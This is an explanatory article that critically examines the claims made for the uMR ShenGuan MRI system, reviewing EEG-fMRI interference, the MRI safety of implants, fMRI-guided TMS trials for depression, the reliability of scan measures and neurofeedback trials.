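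Sainz Martinez and colleagues combined most of these methods at 7 T. The alpha rhythm, at 7 to 13 cycles per second, became visible only after they removed the gradient and heartbeat interference. The faster beta rhythm, up to 30 cycles per second, became visible only after every cleaning step. The cleaned recordings resembled those of a second group of volunteers outside the scanner, differing significantly only in the slowest waves. However, the groups had eight and nine people, too few to detect small differences. The researchers also cleaned the data after the scan and compared average properties of recordings that lasted minutes, whereas a BCI has to recognise a single attempt within a second or so.

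Some recordings made inside a scanner still have to be discarded. *Enhancing Signal and Network Integrity* compared three ways to remove heartbeat interference, using a public dataset of 20 men. The researchers excluded five of them because of excessive interference or missing data. At that rate, a hospital would get no result for a quarter of its patients.

Razmara and colleagues suggest using a weaker magnet. At 0.55 T, the heartbeat interference in the EEG is so small that simpler and faster cleaning may be enough, which would suit closed-loop experiments. Weaker scanners give poorer images, and the team needed ten minutes of data to map activity in the visual cortex. Still, for combining EEG with live feedback, a weaker magnet might well be a better choice than the strong fields that the makers of uMR ShenGuan emphasise.

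### What a device does to the image

In the tests at 7 T, wearing a cap also reduced the stability of the fMRI signal over time, by 6–11% at a resolution of 1.6 millimetres and by 11–17% at 0.8 millimetres. The usual brain networks were still visible. The cap's leads, which disturb the radio field, probably caused the loss of stability.

An implant mainly disturbs the scanner's main magnetic field. Metal magnetises differently from brain tissue, so the field around the implant is slightly too strong in some places and too weak in others. The scanner locates tissue by the frequency of its signal, which depends on the field, so these errors make tissue appear in the wrong place. At 3 T, a field error of less than one part in a million can shift the frequency by 100 cycles per second. If the scanner takes 80 milliseconds to read out an fMRI image, the tissue appears 100 × 0.08 = 8 points away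 from its true position. With points 2 millimetres wide, the error is 16 millimetres, enough to put activity in the wrong fold of the brain.

Software can correct the tissue's position in the image if it has a map of the magnetic field. Very close to the metal, though, the field varies so much within a single point of the image that the signals from its hydrogen nuclei cancel, leaving a dark hole that no later calculation can fill. One answer is to change the electrode. The University of Minnesota's *Tunable Neural Electrodes for MRI-Compatible Brain Signal Recordings* describes a patented carbon-nanotube array whose magnetic properties its makers can tune to match those of brain tissue.

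Shimming instead corrects the field around the device. Errors that change steadily from one side to the other are easy to cancel. Second-order shimming also corrects errors that curve, such as one that is strongest at both ears, and higher orders correct more complicated shapes. But the shim coils sit outside the head and can only produce fields that vary smoothly inside it. The disturbance from a small piece of metal falls off with the cube of the distance, so it is eight times stronger at one centimetre than at two. Higher-order shimming can therefore improve the image across much of the brain but still fail in the tissue beside the implant.

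*Dynamic* shimming changes the correction during the scan. A fixed setting is a compromise for the whole head, whereas a scanner that images one slice at a time can use the best setting for each slice. Researchers proposed the idea in the 1990s and still work on it. *Dynamic higher-order shims for a unipolar head gradient* (Hao, Overweg and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in May, describes a version for 7 T. The advantage shrinks in fast fMRI, where the scanner records several slices at once and has to use one setting for all of them. The changing currents can also induce extra voltages in EEG leads.

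### What the makers say they have solved

China Science Daily reports that the toolkit solves the mutual interference between BCI devices and MRI, which it calls an industry-wide problem. It also says that the higher-order correction protects image quality with complex devices in place. The Chinese word for "in place", 置入, could mean surgically implanted or just placed in the scanner. Tianjin University claimed "high-order dynamic shimming" for the October 2025 platform. The August 2026 launch report doesn't describe the correction as dynamic, so it is unclear whether the commercial package includes that feature.

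Reducing the interference is plausible, as several laboratories have done so with equipment already on sale. "Solving" it is a much bigger claim. The most convincing test would have the same people perform the same task outside the scanner, inside it while it is idle, and during a scan, with the software working live and without using later data. If the software could distinguish imagining a fist from resting in 80% of attempts outside the scanner and 78% during a scan, the remaining interference would hardly matter. If accuracy during a scan fell to 60%, the toolkit would not be good enough for a BCI, even if the recordings looked clean.

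To show how well the shimming works, the makers could publish field maps with the correction on and off, showing the remaining error at different distances from a named implant. An average over the whole brain could hide a large error next to the device. To show that scanning is safe, they would need to measure temperatures at the electrodes during the highest-power scan they allow, separately at 3 T and 5 T. The 9.4 T scanner is for animals, whose smaller heads and shorter leads would give different results.

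### Which implants may enter a scanner

The RNS System, an American stimulator for epilepsy, detects the start of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. Its RNS-320 model has a conditional label. According to NeuroPace's *MRI for Physicians*, patients with this model can have a scan at 1.5 T under certain conditions, while the older RNS-300M is MR Unsafe. A checklist from NeuroPace (2020) requires staff to confirm that the device is in MRI mode and that the patient is lying face up and has no fever. After the scan, the patient has to return to her doctor, who switches MRI mode off and restores the therapy.

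The implant is therefore safe during the scan but isn't treating her. That is only an inconvenience for a follow-up scan, but it rules the device out for a closed loop in which the implant stimulates while the scanner images the brain. Field strength is another obstacle, because a label for 1.5 T covers none of the three strengths announced for uMR ShenGuan. Other manufacturers set conditions for the whole system, not just the stimulator. Medtronic's *Neuromodulation MRI safety status* (2025), for instance, requires the patient to have a complete Medtronic system.

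Less is public about the newer BCIs.

| Device | Construction | MRI conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RNS-320 | Stimulator with leads to the brain | MR Conditional at 1.5 T |
| RNS-300M | Older model of the same system | MR Unsafe |
| NEO | Disc in the skull, eight electrodes outside the brain's tough covering | Unclear from the coverage of its approval |
| Beinao-1 (Beinao No. 1) | Wireless, semi-invasive | Unclear from accounts of its trials |
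| Neuralink N1 | Wireless device in the skull, threads in the brain | No label in the trial listings; one trial excludes people who need MRI |

China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) describes NEO as the first invasive device of its kind to win market approval. The implant is 26 millimetres wide and less than 6 millimetres thick, according to the newspaper 科普时报. The surgeon sets it into a hollow in the skull above the motor cortex. Even if it is safe to scan, the image would probably be worst just beneath it, where a doctor would most like to follow recovery.

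*China's top 10 breakthroughs in science and technology in 2025* reports that Beinao-1 had reached its first group of patients by March 2025. Like NEO, it is electrically active, so it cannot be MR Safe in the FDA's sense. Whether it is MR Conditional or MR Unsafe depends on tests of the finished device. Its wireless design is not enough to make it MR Conditional, because the wires inside the head can still heat up.

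Neuralink's N1 is a rechargeable implant with threads that a robot inserts into the brain, according to CenterWatch's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE*. The entry criteria on the trial site Veeva exclude anyone who needs MRI for an ongoing medical condition. This may be a precaution for an early trial, so it doesn't establish that the N1 is MR Unsafe. Neuralink also uses MRI before the operation to exclude candidates whose brain scans show bleeding or a tumour.

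## Guiding brain stimulation with MRI

The makers of uMR ShenGuan call stimulation "writing to the brain", which overstates what it can do. A square centimetre of human cortex holds several million neurons, and a magnetic pulse from outside the head acts on huge numbers of them at once, regardless of their function. What a person remembers or intends depends on which of those neurons fire together, and no stimulator outside the skull can target them individually.

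Pulses over the stroke patient's motor cortex could make her fingers twitch, and pulses at the back of her head could make her see a flash of light. This is about as close as this kind of stimulation comes to inserting content. In treatment, doctors use it to make a region more or less active, or to change how strongly it works with other regions, and hope that symptoms improve.

### Four ways to stimulate, and what MRI adds

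*Transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS) uses a coil held against the scalp. A brief, strong current in the coil creates a magnetic field that passes almost unhindered through the skull. The field induces a current in the cortex, which makes neurons fire. It weakens quickly with distance, so an ordinary coil reaches only the outer two or three centimetres of the head. Deeper regions respond only through their connections with the surface. The effect also depends on the rate and pattern of the pulses. According to Jiang, Fung and Cheng (2026), in *Research advances in neuronavigated target localization for repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*, doctors treating depression use 5 to 20 pulses a second to excite the left prefrontal cortex, or about one a second to reduce activity in the right. A newer pattern, theta burst, delivers 600 pulses in three minutes, while a standard session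 takes 37.5 minutes.

*Electrical stimulation through the scalp* is much weaker. It usually sends one or two milliamperes between electrodes on the head, and most of the current flows through the skin without entering the brain. The current that does reach the brain rarely makes a resting neuron fire, but it can make the neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. *Effects of different electrical stimulation on depression* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the relative merits of the electrical methods for treating depression as uncertain.

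*Focused ultrasound* can reach deep brain structures without surgery. Many small sources send sound waves through the skull to meet at a spot that can be only a few millimetres across. At high power, the waves heat the tissue there until it dies, and surgeons use this to treat tremor. At low power, they change the activity of neurons without destroying them, but this use is still mostly experimental.

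*Deep brain stimulation* requires surgery to place electrodes in the target. It is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, tremor and dystonia, but its record in depression is mixed. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a review of stimulation for psychiatric disorders, describes one trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved markedly and two larger trials that ended early because active stimulation did no better than the control.

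MRI can help with all four, though in different ways.

| Technique | Before treatment | During treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stimulation | Choose a spot on the cortex | Guide the coil, using the earlier scan | Look for changed connections |
| Electrical stimulation through the scalp | Model how current will spread in this head | Show changes in activity | Look for changed connections |
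| Focused ultrasound | Find the target and help plan a path through the skull | Confirm the position and measure heating | Check for tissue damage |
| Deep brain stimulation | Choose the target and a safe route | Confirm where the electrode went | Compare settings, if the implant's label permits a scan |

China Science Daily lists "real-time navigation" among the functions of uMR ShenGuan, but the term can mean two different things. In ordinary TMS, a camera tracks the coil and the patient's head so that the coil's position can be shown on a scan taken days earlier. The patient sits in a normal chair, and the scanner isn't needed during treatment. Navigating with images taken during treatment is much harder, because the treatment has to take place inside the scanner.

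### From a scan to a coil position

Targeting with functional MRI is best developed for depression. Doctors usually aim TMS at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a large area behind the upper forehead, and traditionally find it with a tape measure. Under the 5 cm rule, they find the spot where a pulse makes the thumb twitch, then move the coil five centimetres forward. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which this put the coil over the intended area in only about a third of patients. The Beam F3 method does better because it accounts for head size, but two people with the same head size can still have quite different brain folds and connections.

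Researchers at Stanford University built a procedure around those connections. It starts from the subgenual cingulate, a small region deep in the middle of the brain that many studies have linked to depression and that an ordinary TMS coil can't reach. Parts of the prefrontal cortex tend to be quiet when the subgenual cingulate is active, and active when it is quiet. In earlier studies, patients whose coil happened to sit over such a spot tended to improve more, so the procedure looks for one to stimulate.

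The patient first lies in the scanner without a task while it records several hundred fMRI images. Each point in the brain then has a series of brightness values, and software compares the series for the subgenual cingulate with the series for every candidate point in the left prefrontal cortex:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

Here xₜ is the signal from the subgenual cingulate in image t, yₜ is the signal from the candidate point, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The correlation r is 1 if the two signals always rise and fall together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The software picks the area where r is most negative, called the most *anticorrelated* area.

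Next, a technician uses a tracking camera to line up the patient's head with the scan and moves the coil until it points at the chosen area. Even with tracking, the coil in a large British trial was typically about half a centimetre from the intended point on the scalp and about 7 degrees off the intended angle.

The technician then finds the lowest strength that makes the patient's hand muscles twitch. The Stanford protocol stimulates at 90% of that strength, adjusted for how deep the target lies. A patient receives 1,800 pulses per session, ten sessions a day, for five days. The total is 90,000 pulses, five times as many as in a standard six-week course of theta burst.

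The calculation is simple, but its result can be unstable. Suppose a ten-minute scan produces 300 images. The blood response is slow, so neighbouring images share much of their information, and the scan may be equivalent to only about 75 independent measurements. The random error in r is then roughly 1/√75, or 0.12. A spot with a true correlation of −0.30 could easily look worse than one with −0.20, and the target might move by centimetres if the patient were scanned again.

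Jiang and colleagues report that researchers have questioned the reliability of targets found this way, particularly those based only on the subgenual cingulate. This region also lies close to the air-filled sinuses, where fMRI loses signal. Stronger magnets make that loss worse, so a 5 T scanner is not automatically better than a 3 T one here. Longer scans help, as does choosing a cluster of points instead of the single most extreme one.

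### The Stanford trials

Stanford researchers tested the treatment against a sham version between 2017 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. The 29 patients had tried an average of five antidepressants without lasting success. Fourteen received real stimulation and 15 received the sham. To disguise the difference, the researchers gave the first seven patients a weak current on the skin that imitated the sensation, and gave the other 22 patients earphones that played imitation pulse noise. Neither the patients nor the staff knew who was getting the sham. Of the 23 patients who guessed, 13 were right, close to chance.

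Four weeks after treatment, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by an average of 52.5% with real stimulation and 11.1% with the sham. The remission rate (the share of patients with few remaining symptoms) at that point was 46% with real stimulation and zero with the sham. The trial's best-known figure, that 11 of the 14 treated patients (79%) went into remission, counts anyone who reached remission at any of five assessments, even if the depression then returned.

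The researchers had planned to recruit 60 people but stopped halfway because the difference was already large. Trials that stop early for success tend to overestimate the benefit. The patients also all came from one clinic and were unusually well educated.

A second Stanford trial gave 24 people the treatment and another 24 the sham. *Stanford neuromodulation therapy for treatment-resistant depression* (2026) reports that after one month, 12 of the treated patients (50.0%) and 5 of the sham group (20.8%) were in remission. The treated patients did about as well as those in the first trial at the same point, and the apparent drop from 79% to 50% comes mostly from stricter counting. The sham group did a good deal better than in the first trial, so the treatment's advantage over the sham was smaller.

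A gentler schedule also seems to work in hospital. In *Connectivity-guided accelerated theta burst stimulation as augmentation for inpatient treatment-resistant depression*, Müller, Onken and colleagues (2026) gave 51 German inpatients three real or sham sessions a day for ten weekdays, on top of their usual care. In the group given real stimulation, 42.3% responded, meaning their depression scores fell by at least half, compared with 13.0% in the sham group. The difference was much smaller when patients rated their own symptoms.

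These trials are good evidence for the treatment as a whole, but none compared one target with another. The Stanford protocol differs from ordinary TMS in its dose, spacing and schedule as well as its use of fMRI. It is unclear which of these features is crucial, according to *Comparison of 5-Day Multidaily Neuronavigated Theta-Burst Sessions*, the plan for a Dutch trial. If most of the benefit comes from giving ten sessions a day, a clinic could achieve it without an MRI scanner.

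### Whether an individual target works better

Four randomised trials addressed the question more directly. In the earliest, Paul Fitzgerald's group used each patient's structural MRI to find a standard anatomical location and compared this with the 5 cm rule. *Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation targeted with MRI based neuro-navigation* (Millet, Harika-Germaneau and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the result at four French hospitals. The British BRIGhTMIND trial, reported in *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2024), used fMRI to choose the target. A trial led by Joseph Taylor, announced in Mass General Brigham's *Personalized Brain Imaging May Improve Outcomes for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, also used fMRI to choose the target.

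| Trial | Patients | MRI-based target | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, in Jiang and colleagues | 51 | Anatomical location | 5 cm rule | Response 48% against 13% |
| Millet and colleagues | 105 | Anatomical location | 5 cm rule | Response 31.8% against 35.6% |
| BRIGhTMIND | 255 | Connection with the insula, from fMRI | F3 site, located with structural MRI | No difference over 26 weeks |
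| Taylor, in Mass General Brigham | 40 | Connection with a depression circuit, from fMRI | F3 site, measured on the scalp | Response 80% against 60% |

The first two trials gave conflicting results on whether finding the anatomical spot more accurately helps. Fitzgerald's group found a large benefit, but the French trial, with about twice as many patients, found none. Millet and colleagues had hoped the response rate would double from 35% to 70%, but it didn't rise. Their patients had only ten sessions, few by current standards, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. But this result fits other evidence. *Comparison of effectiveness of common targeting heuristics in repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* found such similar results for three scalp-based targeting rules that a trial would need at least 1,400 patients to detect a difference between them.

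BRIGhTMIND is harder for supporters of fMRI targeting to dismiss. It was by far the largest of the four, ran at five centres and followed patients for six months. The average difference between the groups was 0.31 points on a depression scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.87 points in favour of fMRI targeting to 1.24 points against it. Even the favourable end of that interval is below the 3-point difference the researchers considered worthwhile for patients.

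The two groups received different pulse patterns, theta burst for the fMRI target and conventional TMS for the standard one. This difference could have hidden a benefit of fMRI targeting, but probably not a large one, since an earlier trial had found theta burst about as effective as conventional TMS. A stronger objection is that BRIGhTMIND may have targeted the wrong circuit. It chose the prefrontal spot most strongly influenced by the right anterior insula, a region involved in noticing what matters. The comparison group also had a camera and a structural scan to keep the coil in place, so the trial tested fMRI against good ordinary targeting rather than a tape measure alone.

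Taylor's team isolated the effect of the target more cleanly by giving everyone the same 90,000 pulses over five days with the same tracking system. BBRF's *Accelerated TMS Guided by Individualized fMRI Connectivity Targeting Outperformed Conventional Targeting* (2026), from the foundation that paid for the trial, explains that the team aimed at the prefrontal spot most strongly connected to a whole-brain "depression circuit" instead of using the subgenual method. Researchers had built the public map of this circuit from 14 datasets on brain injuries that caused depression and stimulation sites that relieved it.

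One month later, the typical improvement was 24 points with this target and 18 with the scalp measurement, according to HealthDay's *Individualized Connectivity-Based Targeting With Accelerated TMS Effective for Depression* (2026). UTHealth Houston's *Personalized Brain Mapping Improves Accelerated TMS Outcomes* (2026) reports remission rates of 65% and 50%, respectively. The difference in improvement was statistically significant. Response rates were 80% and 60%, from which the team calculated that scanning five patients would produce one extra responder.

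However, with 20 patients in each group, those rates mean 16 responders against 12. If the target made no difference, about 30% of such trials would still show a gap of at least four patients. The true advantage in response rate could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 50 percentage points, so "one in five" is a very rough estimate. Taylor and two colleagues have also applied for a patent related to the method.

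Another obstacle is that many clinics can't offer the 41-minute fMRI scan. Of the patients treated without a scan-based target, 60% still responded, so if the trial is right, about three of every four patients who responded to scan-guided treatment would have improved without the scan.

The evidence is not much clearer for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Neuroimaging-Guided Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* pooled randomised trials and found no significant advantage of imaging-guided TMS over sham stimulation. Trials that used each patient's fMRI to choose the target tended to have better results than those that used fixed locations, but the analysis was too small to show whether the targeting was responsible.

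China has the patients and scanners to help answer the question. *Rapid treatment center for depression in China* reports that a few hospitals there already offer the original Stanford protocol. *Efficacy of functional magnetic resonance imaging-guided personalized repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for a trial planned at Xijing Hospital in Xi'an. The trial would test individual fMRI targets in 80 depressed patients with emotional blunting, a dulling of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The paper has no results to compare with the British and American ones.

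Individual fMRI targeting looks promising for some circuits but is unproven, and targeting with a structural scan alone has shown no dependable benefit. A 160-person trial that repeats the comparison between imaging and scalp targets should give a firmer answer. Its main results are expected in September 2030, according to BiotechHunter's *Imaging- vs. Scalp-Targeted Accelerated TMS for Depression*.

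Hospitals may be able to aim brain stimulation at an MRI-based target without expensive equipment. Jiang and colleagues describe a method in which staff tape three markers to the scalp, measure the distance from each to the target on the scan, and use ordinary calipers to find the spot on the head. They report an error of under 3 millimetres, at about a fifth of the cost of a tracking system.

### Stimulating inside the scanner

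In the procedure for depression, the MRI scan is finished before treatment starts. The Tianjin partners claim that their October 2025 installation goes further by linking stimulation to imaging in real time, which is why 龚 calls it an "interactive research platform". This could mean that the images change the stimulation automatically, or only that both happen during the same session. The article doesn't identify which brain signal would alter which setting.

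Laboratories elsewhere have shown that stimulation and fMRI can be done in the same session, despite the heating and interference. For TMS, researchers use a coil without magnetic metal and fire the pulses in short gaps between images. The scanner's magnetic field exerts a force on the current in the coil, so each pulse is loud and jolts the coil slightly. In 2023, a University of Pennsylvania team using this approach in people with depression found that pulses to prefrontal spots chosen by fMRI changed activity in the subgenual cingulate. This supports the reasoning behind connectivity-based targeting, because it shows that the effect can spread from the brain's surface to a region the coil can't reach directly.

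In 2025 a team from University College London and Oxford did something similar with ultrasound. Seven healthy volunteers lay in a scanner wearing a helmet with 256 ultrasound sources. The researchers targeted a tiny visual relay deep in the thalamus and saw activity rise in the visual cortex, which receives signals from it. A different pulse pattern lowered that activity for at least 40 minutes. The images confirmed that the ultrasound had reached the right circuit, but the researchers still decided what to do next.

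fMRI may help doctors choose settings for deep brain stimulation, which can otherwise take many clinic visits. A Toronto-led team scanned 67 people with Parkinson's disease at 3 T while their implants ran at good and poor settings. Good settings mainly engaged the brain's movement circuit. A computer model trained on this pattern in 39 of the patients distinguished good settings from poor ones with 88% accuracy. A doctor could use such a model to try several settings during one scan, although the patient would need an implant that can safely stay on in the scanner.

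In 2022, a group at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Oklahoma published a protocol that is probably the nearest thing to stimulation steered by brain activity. Software applied a weak alternating current through the scalp, used fMRI to measure how closely a frontal and a parietal region were working together, and then chose the next frequency and timing to try. The group showed in a pilot experiment that this loop ran, but not that it improved anyone's health.

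Such loops are slow because the software has to wait for the blood response and average several repetitions. At one minute per combination, testing every combination of four frequencies, four strengths and four locations would take 64 minutes, though a clever search can skip many of them. Deciding what the software should optimize is harder, at least in depression. Patients improve over days, but the software has to judge each setting within minutes, so it needs an immediate change in the brain that reliably predicts recovery. Stanford researchers have found changes in connectivity after treatment, one of which was associated with improvement, but that is still far from a signal that software could use to adjust stimulation during a session.

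Doctors already use live MRI to guide one brain treatment, high-power ultrasound for tremor. The frequency at which hydrogen nuclei in water wobble drops by about 0.01 parts per million for each degree of warming, or 1.3 cycles per second at 3 T, so the scanner can map temperature every few seconds. The surgeon first warms the target gently, asks the patient to draw a spiral or hold out a hand, and moves the focus if the tremor hasn't eased. Once it eases, the surgeon raises the power and destroys the tissue. This works because temperature is easy to measure and the effect on tremor is immediate. But the scanner measures temperature, not neural activity, and the treatment can't be undone.

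Researchers use EEG rather than MRI to match stimulation to brain activity from moment to moment. *Brain oscillation-synchronized stimulation for major depression* describes a trial in Tübingen that triggers TMS pulses according to the patient's brain rhythms and compares this with standard theta burst over 20 sessions. Each pulse must be timed to within milliseconds to hit the right part of a rhythm. fMRI is too slow for this because dozens more cycles would pass before it detected the rhythm's effect on the blood.

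## Whether brain plasticity can be measured and controlled in a closed loop

The blood response that fMRI measures is too slow to time a magnetic pulse to a brain rhythm, but it may be fast enough to track neural plasticity, which is lasting change in the brain's structure, connections or function. Plasticity builds up over hours to months, so a delay of a few seconds hardly matters.

The makers of uMR ShenGuan centre their slogan on plasticity. A spokesperson for the research team told Li that the system makes brain plasticity "measurable and controllable". The Chinese text in China Science Daily is slightly weaker, because its verb, 推动, means that the system pushes plasticity towards being measurable and controllable.

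For the slogan to be true of the stroke patient in Tianjin, MRI must be able to detect a lasting change in her own brain, not only in a group average. That change must come from plasticity rather than from noise or altered blood flow. A treatment must be able to push the change in a chosen direction, and doing so must make her healthier, for example by giving her better use of her hand. Her hand could also improve without anyone measuring or controlling her plasticity, as patients' hands did long before MRI existed.

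### What MRI can measure

Researchers look for plasticity with four main kinds of MRI measurement, none of which shows individual connections between neurons. *Activation* is how much the BOLD signal rises during a task, such as squeezing a ball. *Functional connectivity* is how closely the signals from two regions rise and fall together. *Fractional anisotropy*, often calculated from diffusion imaging, is 0 if water moves equally in all directions and close to 1 if it moves along a single line, as it tends to in a tight bundle of nerve fibres. *Volume* is the size of a brain structure in an anatomical image.

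A doctor using any of these to follow a patient has to know how much the result varies when nothing has changed. Researchers find this out by scanning people twice and calculating the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which *Model Specification and the Reliability of fMRI Results* describes as the variance between people divided by the total variance. The ICC is 1 if the scans have no error and 0 if all the apparent differences between people are noise.

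ICC values for fMRI are often low. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* cites a meta-analysis of 90 studies in which task activation had an average ICC of 0.397. A common guideline rates values below 0.4 as poor. Some tasks have higher values, and *The YOUth cohort study* found averages of 0.44 to 0.64 for activation in selected regions. It found an average of 0.36 for connectivity and cites a meta-analysis that reported 0.29 for single connections.

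Longer gaps between scans may reduce repeatability further. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites ICC values of about 0.13 to 0.37 for a social task that people repeated months apart, an interval closer to the one a doctor would use to follow treatment. Anatomical measurements are much more repeatable. The volumes of large brain structures often have an ICC above 0.9 if the patient returns to the same scanner.

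### The smallest change a scan can detect in one patient

The reliability of a measurement determines how large a change has to be before a doctor can distinguish it from error:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, or how much people typically differ from the average. Multiplying it by √(1 − reliability) gives the typical error of one scan. Comparing two scans combines the errors of both, which adds the factor of √2. The 1.96 sets the limit so that only 5% of patients whose brains haven't changed would exceed it.

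Suppose a measure of activation has a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.5. The typical error of one scan is 10 × √0.5, or 7.1 points, and the typical error of a difference between two scans is 10 points. The smallest detectable change is therefore 19.6 points, almost two standard deviations. A patient who started at the average would have to score higher than about 97% of people before her doctor could be confident that her activation had changed.

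| Reliability | Measurement with roughly this reliability | Smallest detectable change if SD is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | One functional connection | 23.4 |
| 0.40 | Activation, average of 90 studies | 21.5 |
| 0.50 | The example above | 19.6 |
| 0.64 | Activation in a more reliable task | 16.6 |
| 0.90 | Volume of a large structure | 8.8 |

If the errors are independent, averaging four scans before treatment and four after it halves the limit to 9.8 points. Averaging over patients also lowers the limit. For the mean change of 25 people, it is 19.6 divided by 5, or about 4 points. A trial can therefore show that a treatment changes brains on average even if no doctor could tell whether it had changed a particular patient's brain.

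But a low ICC doesn't always mean a large error. If a task activates everyone's motor cortex about equally, people differ little and even a modest error makes the ICC low. With an SD of 2 points and a reliability of 0.4, the smallest detectable change is 4.3 points, so a treatment that changed activation by 10 points would be easy to detect. The makers could measure their own system's error by scanning the same people twice at each field strength, and publish the results. They would also need to measure the error when a patient has one scan at 3 T and the next at 5 T, because the BOLD signal differs between the two.

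### Other reasons for a change in the image

A change too large to be noise may still be unrelated to plasticity. The BOLD signal depends on blood vessels as well as neurons, so a new blood-pressure drug or a narrowing artery can alter it. Breathing also affects it, because shallow breathing raises carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels in the brain. This is a particular problem for measuring connectivity, since one deep breath changes the signal in many regions at once and makes them appear to be working together.

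A patient may also do the task differently the second time. If she squeezes harder in June than in March, her motor cortex will probably be more active whether or not it has reorganised. In *Self-modulation of motor cortex activity after stroke*, Sanders, Fleming and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by giving patients a force sensor and asking them to squeeze to a fixed level, about a quarter of their maximum.

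Diffusion and volume measurements don't depend on blood oxygen, but swelling and even hydration can affect them. Fractional anisotropy can also rise where two bundles of fibres cross and one is lost, because water then moves more uniformly along the remaining bundle.

### How people learn to control a brain region

The most direct way to control brain activity with a scanner is real-time fMRI neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of activity in part of their brain and try to change it. *Randomized Clinical Trial of Real-Time fMRI Amygdala Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder* describes one of the most successful attempts. The trial included 36 unmedicated adults with depression. About half trained the left amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that, in people with depression, responds weakly to happy memories.

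In the scanner, the patient first rested for 40 seconds while software measured the average signal from her amygdala. She then recalled happy memories for 40 seconds. Every two seconds the software compared the latest signal, S, with the average at rest:

change (%) = 100 × (S − S_rest) / S_rest

It averaged the result with the two before it, to smooth out noise, and showed the average as the height of a red bar. A blue bar showed the level to aim for. If a memory of a wedding raised the red bar after a few seconds, she could stay with it, and if not, she could try another. She then counted backwards for 40 seconds before the cycle began again. At the end of the session she recalled happy memories without the bar, to test whether she could still raise the signal.

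The control group did the same, but their bar showed activity in a parietal region that probably has little to do with emotion. Neither the patients nor the staff knew who was in which group. A week after the second of two sessions, the average depression score had fallen from 23.5 to 11.9 in the amygdala group, and from 23.8 to 21.9 in the control group. Scores fell by at least half in 12 patients in the amygdala group and 2 in the control group.

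Those are remarkable results for two sessions, but the trial was small and followed patients for only a week. The researchers estimated that treating four people would produce one extra remission, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 50 people.

### Trials with sham feedback

Other blinded trials had weaker results. *Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder* taught patients to lower amygdala activity after hearing an account of their own trauma. *Effects of fMRI neurofeedback of right inferior frontal cortex* tested boys with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on a task that required them to withhold responses. Sanders and colleagues trained stroke survivors.

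| Condition | People | Control of the brain, compared with sham | Symptoms or behaviour, compared with sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 36 | Better | 12 responders against 2 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 25 | Better 30 days later | No significant difference |
| ADHD | 88 | No difference during successful stopping | No difference in stopping |
| Stroke | 24 | Better within a day, no build-up over days | No difference on the main hand test |

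In the ADHD trial, the largest of the four, very few of the boys who received real feedback learned to control the target region. The real-feedback group slowed down more after mistakes than the sham group, which may be useful, but the researchers had set out to improve stopping.

On average, people can learn to control the signal. Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological artefact control in real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, combined 47 comparisons of activation with real and sham feedback. At the end of training, people given real feedback did better by 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.84), which puts a typical person in that group ahead of about three-quarters of the sham group. For connectivity, the difference was 0.46 standard deviations in eight studies.

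Some of these people may have been controlling their breathing rather than their neural activity. Of the 227 studies in the review, 18% mentioned recording breathing or heartbeat, and 69% reported no correction for breathing during the feedback itself. But the studies that corrected for these effects found about as much control as the rest (0.73 against 0.68), so breathing probably doesn't explain most of the learning.

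Better control of brain activity has not reliably improved health. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* (Berman, Cowansage and colleagues, 2025) combined two sham-controlled fMRI trials in PTSD and found an effect on symptoms of −0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.54, so the true effect could still be moderate in either direction. *Using functional MRI neurofeedback to modulate self blame*, a 2026 study of people with depression, did not establish that participants could consistently control the target region.

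### The placebo dispute

A neurofeedback session has much in common with a good placebo. The patient spends hours with attentive staff and impressive equipment, practises a mental skill, and sees a display that indicates she is succeeding. Berman and colleagues found that neurofeedback for PTSD looked better in trials against waiting lists or usual care than in trials against sham feedback. Most of the trials with better results used EEG, so the type of control group may not fully explain the gap.

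Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood*, tried to find out why neurofeedback improves mood. They asked 25 healthy people to lower activity in the amygdala, to lower it in the subgenual cingulate, and to raise it in both, without telling them which task they were doing. If the brain change itself improved mood, raising activity should have had a different effect from lowering it. Instead, mood improved when people felt they had succeeded, whichever direction they were training. But the volunteers didn't improve at the task over six sessions, so the experiment can't rule out that the brain change itself helps patients who do learn.

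A trial in patients with depression gives the placebo explanation more support. Mehler, Sokunbi and colleagues (2018), in *Targeting the affective brain*, trained one group on brain regions involved in emotion and another on regions that respond to pictures of places. Both groups improved by similar amounts.

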